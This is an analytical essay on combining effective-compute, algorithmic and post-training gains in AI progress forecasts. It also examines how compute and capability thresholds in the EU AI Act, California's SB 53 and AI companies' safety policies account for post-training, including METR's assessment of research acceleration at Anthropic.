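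Aschenbrenner partly avoids the mistake. In his closing summary, he compares past with projected growth in base effective compute, and separately compares the change from base model to chatbot with the change from chatbot to agent. Earlier in *Situational Awareness*, however, he writes that a 100,000× increase in effective compute would produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and then presents unhobbling as a further gain. This treats the earlier jump as the result of base model improvements alone, although unhobbling contributed to it.

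The same ambiguity affects other measures of progress. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* uses "1 GPT" as a unit of capability and equates it with a 1,000× increase in effective compute, or 3 OOMs. At 1.13 OOMs per year, a new generation arrives every 2.7 years, and at 1.61 OOMs per year, every 1.9 years. The shorter interval is right only if the 3 OOMs include the post-training gains of past generations, such as those from the human feedback that turned GPT-3 into an assistant.

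### From OOMs to human ability

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt tried to measure the distance without relying on a past generation of models. He estimates that each OOM of effective compute moves an AI system up by about one standard deviation (SD) within a human profession, or perhaps slightly more. In a profession of two million people, the median worker ranks about one millionth, someone 1 SD higher about 300,000th, and someone 3 SDs higher about 2,700th. He uses 1.2 SDs per OOM in his calculations and assumes that each OOM also lets developers run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed.

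Some of the evidence comes from comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams with known human score distributions. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, which implies a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SD per OOM.

Greenblatt then looked at three of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. In competitive programming and on AIME, each was about 1 SD better than the one before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and he thinks a similar ratio between o1-preview and o1 is plausible. These figures also give about 1 SD per OOM of compute.

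The agreement is less reassuring because the OOMs measure different things. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they mostly measure pretraining. Between the reasoning models, as Greenblatt explains in a footnote, they measure effective compute spent on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning took only about 1 per cent of o1's training compute, using ten times as much would have increased the total by 9 per cent, or 0.04 OOM. A gain of one SD from that increase would be equivalent to about 27 SDs per OOM of total training compute.

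A forecaster could convert reinforcement learning compute into its pretraining equivalent before pooling the results. On Ord's figures, reinforcement learning needs three times as many OOMs as pretraining for the same gain, so 1 SD per OOM of reinforcement learning would become 3 SDs per OOM of pretraining. His critic's estimate would make it 1.5 to 2 SDs. The estimates from the exam results and the reasoning models would then no longer agree, but they don't have to, since reinforcement learning trains models on exactly the kind of problem used in AIME and programming contests.

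Greenblatt gives the figure with "huge error bars" and calls the post unusually speculative. He also considered evidence that gave higher numbers. The relationship between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 SDs per OOM, and the progress of the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero during training suggests 2 to 4, or closer to 1 without search during play. He expects the SD model to overestimate how fast progress will be around the level of the best humans. He adds that AI systems will have a different profile of strengths from people, and that extra ability could become much less valuable beyond the human range.

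The conversion from OOMs of effective compute to SDs of ability can affect predicted dates more than the sum does. Greenblatt puts the gap between a median researcher at an AI company and the best few at about 3 SDs. If each OOM adds 1 SD, crossing that gap takes three years at 1 OOM a year and two years at 1.5 OOMs a year. If each OOM adds 3 SDs, it takes one year and eight months, respectively.

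### Forecasts with an explicit post-training term

Davidson and colleagues offered the compute-equivalent gain as a "common currency" for comparing techniques. Several forecasts go further and use it in a total.

Lifland and colleagues extrapolated post-training gains at 1 OOM a year in their central trend, 0.6 in their lowest and 1.6 in their highest. If compute and algorithms contribute another 1 OOM a year, the total would reach a target 6 OOMs away in 3 years on the central trend, 3.8 years on the lowest and 2.3 years on the highest.

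But they meant the trend for a different purpose. They wanted to know how dangerous a leaked or openly released model might become as people invented new techniques for it, so they tried to hold the base model fixed. They distinguish this from progress in base models with the techniques held fixed, and from actual progress, in which both improve. Adding progress in techniques to progress in base models gives actual progress only if newer models gain as much from each technique as older ones did. They mention one reason to doubt this, OpenAI's report that GPT-4 benefits less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 does.

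Their trend also includes increased spending, because later scaffolds use more computation per answer. At a constant cost, the trend would be slower. Lifland and colleagues guessed that this upward bias roughly offsets their omission of gains that no paper had measured.

Their averaging across tasks introduces a further error. For a model that browses the web, they assumed a 20× gain on question answering, which they counted as two of five equally important kinds of task, and calculated an average gain of 20 × 2/5 = 8×. Gains that will be summed in OOMs must also be averaged in OOMs, which gives 20 to the power 2/5, or only 3.3×, if browsing doesn't help with the other three kinds.

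MacAskill and Moorhouse add post-training to a different total, the combined research effort of all AI systems, and ask how quickly it could grow. Inference efficiency improves about 10× a year and inference compute grows 2.5×, so AI research effort could grow 25× a year. Including the 3× from post-training raises this to 75×. A million-fold increase would then take 3.2 years instead of 4.3.

This use of the multiplier is harder to justify than its use in a forecast of the best models' abilities, because the 25× counts how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips, and the company can run fewer if each one reasons for longer. Little in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* depends on the larger number. The paper says in its conclusion that AI cognitive labour is growing more than twentyfold a year, and its ten-year projection multiplies a 10,000× increase in training compute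 by a 1,000× increase in algorithmic efficiency, with no separate term for post-training. The paper also cautions that the inputs to training are complementary, so gains in only one of them can't be extrapolated over many orders of magnitude.

Another way to include post-training is to raise software's share of progress. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland lists 35 per cent from Epoch AI's website and about 50 per cent from Anson Ho's informal estimate. He understands post-training to be the main reason for the difference. Lifland's own best guess is 55 per cent, or about 6.3× a year. If compute adds *g* OOMs a year and software makes up a share *s* of progress, total progress is *g* / (1 − *s*). With compute growing 4.5× a year, the three shares imply these dates:

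| Software's share | Gain from software | Total progress | Time to a target 6 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.2× a year | 1.0 OOM a year | 6.0 years |
| 50% | 4.5× a year | 1.3 OOMs a year | 4.6 years |
| 55% | 6.3× a year | 1.45 OOMs a year | 4.1 years |

A forecaster who starts from the higher shares has already counted post-training. Adding another half-OOM to the bottom row would count it twice and bring the predicted date forward to 3.1 years. The same double counting affects residual estimates from benchmark scores.

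Forethought's work on software progress includes post-training less directly. Davidson asks whether AI systems that automated research on their own software would improve at an accelerating rate. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. He starts from 1.4 and doubles it to 2.8, because he estimates that one doubling of training efficiency improves capabilities about as much as two doublings of runtime efficiency. He then adjusts *r* upwards for fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, which the earlier estimate left out.

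In the simplest version of such a model, research speeds up in proportion to the quality of the software, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. At *r* = 2.8, this factor is 0.64. If post-training raised *r* by a fifth, the factor would be 0.61, which would hardly change the predicted date. When *r* is near 1, the same increase can turn a slowdown into an acceleration. At *r* = 0.9, each doubling takes longer than the last, but raising *r* by a fifth gives 1.08, and each doubling then takes less time. The post-training term therefore matters most if the other estimates are too optimistic, which they may be. In an article listed under Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Whitfill write that this debate rests on data and assumptions that are "shakier than most people realize".

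### The record to late 2026

Aschenbrenner's deadline is the end of 2027, so his date can't be graded yet. In June 2026, Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, judged three of the essay's major predictions to be on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, does not depend on effective compute. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Anthropic's Claude check the essay's claims against evidence from before April 2026, and Edison also used AI to help write the scorecard.

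Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic says it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without help. Doing that would be harder than doing the work of one researcher. The evidence fits a forecast of 2027 reasonably well but does not prove it.

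Even a correct date would not show that the sum was correct, because Aschenbrenner never calculated how many OOMs an AI researcher requires. He argued that another large jump could plausibly be enough. If models reach that level in 2027, they could do so after 3 OOMs of base progress and a lot of unhobbling, or after 6 OOMs of base progress and very little unhobbling.

OpenAI's pretraining losses give a rough test of the base term. At 1 OOM a year, OpenAI should have gained about 2.7 OOMs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. Yet GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which suggests that its base model had gained much less. Loss then fell rapidly in 2026, to about 0.76, which corresponds to a gain of between 1.6 and 4.0 OOMs, depending on the unknown floor. The forecast of 3.7 OOMs for November 2026 is near the top of that range.

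So the straight line described OpenAI's base models poorly for almost three years, even if they have since caught up with it. Capabilities kept rising during that time because post-training and longer reasoning compensated for the shortfall.

This supports Aschenbrenner's judgement that unhobbling was as important as the other drivers. He also suggested in *Situational Awareness* that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, correct their errors and reason for much longer. OpenAI's o1, released three months later, worked roughly this way. His exchange rate has also held up tolerably well. Extended thinking made one Claude model's output 10 to 20 times longer, which at the rate from Hex would equal 0.8 to 1.1 OOMs of training compute. Epoch AI's central estimate for early reasoning models was 1 OOM, although that includes the effects of the training as well as the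 extra length.

The record does not support adding a steady half-OOM a year from post-training to base-model gains. Suppose a forecaster expected 1 OOM a year from base models and 0.5 from post-training, but the true figures were 0.5 and 1. The total is 1.5 in both cases, so the forecast still matches it after two years. If post-training gains then stop, a target that was originally 6 OOMs away will take another three years at the forecaster's base-model rate but six at the true rate.

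The latest acceleration has the same ambiguity. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers whether Anthropic's Mythos, released two months after Claude Opus 4.6, shows that progress has sped up. He warns that Mythos is a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. A one-off gain in the compute term can mislead a forecaster as easily as one from post-training.

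### Extrapolating measured capability

Forecasters can avoid the sum by plotting capability directly against time. A trend in benchmark scores already reflects the combined effect of compute, algorithms and post-training, including any overlap between techniques and any change in multipliers with scale, so forecasters don't have to convert each gain into compute. Lifland and colleagues came to prefer this approach for most purposes.

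Greenblatt also offers a version of it. He supposes that a year of fully automated AI research would bring five years of progress at the old rate, and that AI systems had earlier taken two years to cross the 3-SD gap between the median researcher and the best few. Five years of progress would then carry them 2.5 such gaps, or 7.5 SDs, beyond the best researchers. His calculation in OOMs gives 7.2 SDs. The two results don't independently confirm each other, because the two years is an assumption and almost exactly matches what the OOM method predicts. At his rates of 1.2 OOMs a year and 1.2 SDs per OOM, crossing a 3-SD gap would take 2.1 years.

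Redwood Research's version also needs a correction for any speedup AI gave to research while models crossed the gap, since crossing it at the old rate of progress would have taken longer. In one of Greenblatt's examples, models cross the gap in one year while research runs three times as fast as before. The gap then equals three years of progress at the old rate, so five years at that rate would cover only 1.7 gaps, or about 5 SDs.

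One-off gains cause a similar problem. If a post-training technique adds 1 OOM during a two-year period, the measured trend for that period is 0.5 OOM a year too steep. Extending that trend treats the one-off gain as a permanent rate. Adding a third half-OOM has the same effect, but a critic can see that term and question it. The predicted date can therefore depend heavily on the period chosen. On Epoch AI's capability index, a gain of 42 points would take three years at the 14 points a year seen since the first reasoning models, but seven years at the 6 points a year of models without reasoning.

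MIRI's estimate of 1.76 OOMs a year also has no separate terms to combine, but it measures how quickly developers catch up with existing models. Using it to predict when the best models will reach a new capability would require the additional assumption that gains at the frontier are the same size as gains in catching up.

A measured trend also works as a forecast only while the mix of causes stays the same. If growth in training compute halved, a forecaster would need to know how much of the 14 points a year came from compute. If compute contributed half, the trend would fall to 10.5 points a year and the target 42 points away would take four years. If it contributed a quarter, the trend would fall to about 12.3 points a year and the target would take 3.4 years. Both estimates assume that gains from algorithms and post-training would continue unchanged when compute growth slowed.

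## What the sum does to capability thresholds

Laws and company safety policies set thresholds at which a developer has to report a model, test it or guard it more closely. Some thresholds are based on training operations, some on effective compute, and others on how well a model performs dangerous tasks. If a safety policy relies on the sum, an error that would move a forecast by a year could leave a dangerous model untested.

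### Training operations in law

The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that regulators presume a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk. A recital, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, adds fine-tuning and synthetic data generation to the pretraining total if they are meant to make the model more capable before deployment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

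Both laws therefore include post-training in the same sum as pretraining. This sum doesn't require the conditions that multipliers do, because an operation is the same unit whatever the developer uses it for. But it measures how much compute the developer used, which can be very different from how much the model improved.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses 1 per cent as many on reinforcement learning that improves the model as much as a 10× increase in pretraining compute would. Effective compute rises by 1 OOM, but the legal count rises by only 0.004 OOM, to 9.09 × 10²⁵, which is still below California's threshold. If the developer had used as many operations for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁶, above the threshold even if the extra training had barely helped. Better prompts and longer reasoning add nothing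 to the legal count because they use no training operations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), such a company may become the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators judge this case by case, but they generally presume a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

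The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the developer's later fine-tuning is always part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

A third of the original model's training compute is far more than most enhancements need. For a model the size of GPT-4, it is about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT took about 0.31 per cent as much compute as pretraining, or about a hundredth of the EU threshold. Yet on some tests it improved performance as much as a more than 130-fold increase in pretraining compute would have. Even Minerva's fine-tuning, which used the most compute in their survey at about 10 per cent, would use less than a third of the compute needed to trigger the presumption. The case-by-case test could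 still cover a modification that uses little compute but makes a model much more dangerous, but the compute count would give regulators no reason to look at it.

Davidson and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They estimated that the compute to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million and noted that fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01 per cent as much as pretraining, which would be under $5,000. A regulator monitoring large collections of AI chips could find the few companies able to pretrain such a model, but not the many people able to improve one.

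### Effective compute in company policies

AI companies tried using effective compute, a measure meant to also reflect better methods. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every 4× increase in effective compute. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have taken without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and proposed estimating it from measures such as loss. But loss doesn't reflect most of what fine-tuning does, so the policy also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

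OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough, but it gave no method for calculating effective compute. It accounted for post-training in the tests themselves, which covered both base models and versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every 6× increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

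At the growth rates that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, these triggers would call for tests at the following intervals:

| Company | Increase in effective compute | Interval without post-training (1.13 OOMs a year) | Interval with post-training (1.61 OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2× | 3.2 months | 2.2 months |
| Anthropic | 4× | 6.4 months | 4.5 months |
| Google DeepMind | 6× | 8.3 months | 5.8 months |

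Leaving out a steady 3× a year from post-training makes each interval about 40 per cent too long. A fixed time limit corrects for that reasonably well, since post-training would add only 1.3× in three months or 1.7× in six. It works less well when gains come all at once. Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain for early reasoning models was 10×, more than enough to set off any of these triggers by itself, and a developer relying on the time limit might not test for it until months later.

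Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept both kinds of trigger. It required tests when a model was 4× ahead in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The policy measured those improvements in calendar time because Anthropic had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. Anthropic supplied the informal estimate of 3× a year for forecasts of AI progress, but didn't use such a number in its own safety policy.

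Anthropic had allowed at most three months between rounds of tests until it finished one round three days late. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushing the work of getting a model to perform at its best. The same review found that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting and choosing the best of several answers. A longer interval gives testers time to include such techniques, but also leaves more time for new ones to appear between tests.

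Under the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, crossing an effective-compute trigger called for testing, and whether stronger safeguards were required depended on how close the model's tested capabilities were to a threshold. If a rough total of effective compute is too high, the developer runs an unnecessary test, which is a much smaller mistake than skipping a necessary one. Including an uncertain post-training gain is therefore easier to justify in a trigger for testing than in a forecast, where an overestimate is as wrong as an underestimate.

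Both companies have since moved away from these triggers. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and any update that brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published Risk Reports. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes most thresholds by what AI systems can do, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Anthropic says it can't yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

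### How an average can hide a dangerous gain

Suppose a developer measures ten skills, one of them dangerous, and a new enhancement is worth 100× on the dangerous skill and 1× on the other nine. The geometric mean of the ten multipliers is about 1.6×, or 0.2 OOMs, which is too small to reach even a 2× trigger. But the enhancement adds 2 OOMs on the dangerous skill, so a model that had been 1.5 OOMs short of the dangerous level would now be 0.5 OOMs past it.

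The dangerous skill would have to improve about a million-fold for the average to reach 4×. The arithmetic mean of the original gains is 10.9×, so a developer who used it would run the tests. But the arithmetic mean would rise just as much if the 100× gain were on a harmless skill. Giving the dangerous skill more weight also helps, though that skill would need 30 per cent of the total weight for a 100× gain to reach a 4× trigger.

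The opposite error is also possible. Suppose an enhancement is worth 5× on each of nine easy tests but nothing on a tenth that measures the dangerous skill. The geometric mean is 4.3×, enough to set off a 4× trigger although the danger hasn't changed. Scores near the maximum and flawed scoring programs, such as those Lyu examined, can both produce such gains.

A false alarm of this kind wastes some testing time if crossing the threshold only triggers tests. If crossing it automatically restricts the model, users lose access for no reason, and the developer may respond more slowly to the next alarm.

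Setting a separate threshold for each dangerous skill, and acting when a model crosses any of them, fixes both errors. A large gain on general knowledge then can't trigger the threshold for biological weapons, and poor translation can't hide a large gain in chemistry. This also removes the need to convert gains into compute. If testers give the finished model its tools, prompts and scaffold, its score already reflects how the improvements combine.

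### The safety buffer

A test can only include techniques that exist when testers run it. Davidson and colleagues recommend using the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound on what the model could later do. They also propose a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures start below the capability level considered dangerous. The model should then stay below that level even after people find new ways to enhance it.

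A developer can build the buffer into the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 approach, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks.

The right size for a buffer depends on how future gains will combine. Suppose a score of 60 is dangerous, each OOM of training compute adds 10 points, and three future techniques will each be worth 5× when used alone. The safe starting point for protective measures then depends on how much the techniques overlap:

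| How the three techniques combine | Joint gain | In OOMs | Score at which protection must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| They multiply in full | 125× | 2.1 | 39 |
| The second and third each keep half their OOMs | 25× | 1.4 | 46 |
| Together they add no more than one of them | 5× | 0.7 | 53 |

A developer who assumes complete overlap would release a model scoring 52 with no extra protection, but that model would eventually score 73 if the techniques multiply in full. Assuming full multiplication would lead a developer to restrict a model that scores 40, even though complete overlap would leave it at 47. If overlap is heavy, as Davidson and colleagues suspected, a smaller buffer would be enough. If the techniques depend on each other, even the 2.1 OOMs could be too little.

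Larger models often gain more from enhancements, so a buffer based on last year's model may be too small for this year's.

Anthropic's first policy included a buffer of 6× in effective compute, chosen to be larger than the 4× increase allowed between tests. A model that had only just passed one round of tests could grow by 4× before the next, leaving a margin of 1.5× for any other improvement. A single technique worth 5× would far exceed that margin. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had not designed the tests in one area around the 6× buffer, because its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and thought the risk was minimal, since capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

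Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it can monitor how people use the model and block dangerous enhancements. That works for a model the developer runs on its own computers. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, so the buffer has to cover every technique people will invent while the model is still in use. Over two years, SaferAI's lowest and highest trends for a fixed model would require buffers of 1.2 and 3.2 OOMs, so protection in the example would start at a score of 48 or 28, respectively.

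### A threshold for the speed of progress

One threshold in Anthropic's current policy covers AI systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. The cost limit matters for post-training because an enhancement that makes every answer a hundred times as expensive might give a model the required ability but push it over the limit.

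For a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, so that a continuing trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration. According to a footnote, if normal yearly progress is a 3× increase in compute and a 3× improvement in algorithms, or 9× in effective compute, double the rate is about 81×. The rate is therefore measured in orders of magnitude, and doubles from 0.95 to 1.91 a year. Doubling the yearly multiplier would give only 18×.

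In November 2026, METR published an assessment of whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main result, that on well-specified tasks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

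METR's unit is points a year on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. If points on the index rise in proportion to OOMs of effective compute, its estimates can be put in the same terms as the footnote, using Anthropic's illustrative 9× as the normal year:

| Estimate | Rate compared with normal | Equivalent yearly increase in effective compute |
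|---|---|---|
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 22× |
| Anthropic, low end of the 95 per cent interval | 1.5 | 27× |
| Anthropic, central estimate | 1.9 | 65× |
| Threshold in Anthropic's policy | 2.0 | 81× |
| Anthropic, high end of the interval | 2.8 | 470× |

Unlike most of the sums that forecasters make, the comparison of rates doesn't require knowing how many points an OOM is worth. The same conversion rate applies before and after the acceleration, so it cancels out. It stops cancelling if the conversion rate changes, for example because newer models gain more from each OOM.

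The index and the footnote also cover different things. Benchmark scores reflect post-training, while Anthropic's example mentions only compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose those two together normally bring 9× a year and post-training brings another 3×, for a total of 27×. If the post-training gain jumps to 27× while the other two stay the same, total progress rises to 243× a year, which is 1.67 times the normal rate in OOMs. Comparing 243× with the 9× baseline, which leaves out post-training, would give 2.5 and wrongly put the company over the threshold.

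Post-training may also explain the acceleration. After METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out on LessWrong (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Since each company had sped up about twofold once, nostalgebraist asked whether Anthropic's acceleration came from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, the rate would have doubled without meeting the threshold's automation requirement.

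METR gives more weight to automation. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Improvements in reinforcement learning could still be part of it, and AI assistance could have helped to produce them. Outsiders can't weigh these explanations properly because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the assessment, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

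Anthropic's position changed between August and November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In the footnote's terms, 1.97 is an increase of 76× a year and the threshold is 81×, a trivial difference compared with an interval of 27× to 470×.

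In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

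Later in November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough. METR measured recent progress in index points, while Anthropic's judgement includes progress still to come. Neither needed to add a separate post-training multiplier to pretraining compute.

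### Why compute triggers are still useful

Before a training run begins, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will take. The EU AI Act relies on this when it requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. According to one of the Act's recitals, developers can tell in advance whether a general-purpose model will cross the threshold because training one takes considerable planning, including the allocation of compute. A capability test can only be run once there is a model to test, and by then staff may already be using the model or someone may have stolen its weights.

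Training operations are also fairly easy to check, since they require chips, electricity and money, and a developer can't reduce the count by choosing an easier benchmark or a weaker prompt. A compute trigger works best as a first filter for which developers must run tests, with the next steps based on the results. The AI Act partly works this way. A developer can argue that a model above 10²⁵ operations doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

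Adding post-training multipliers to the legal count would lose much of this advantage. The developer would have to finish post-training and measure its effect before knowing whether the law applied, and the answer would depend on the choice of test. A legislature could instead lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. This would cover models whose post-training is worth 10×, but also equally large models with hardly any post-training. Lowering the threshold this way amounts to giving every model a multiplier of 10, which legislators would have to revise whenever post-training improved.
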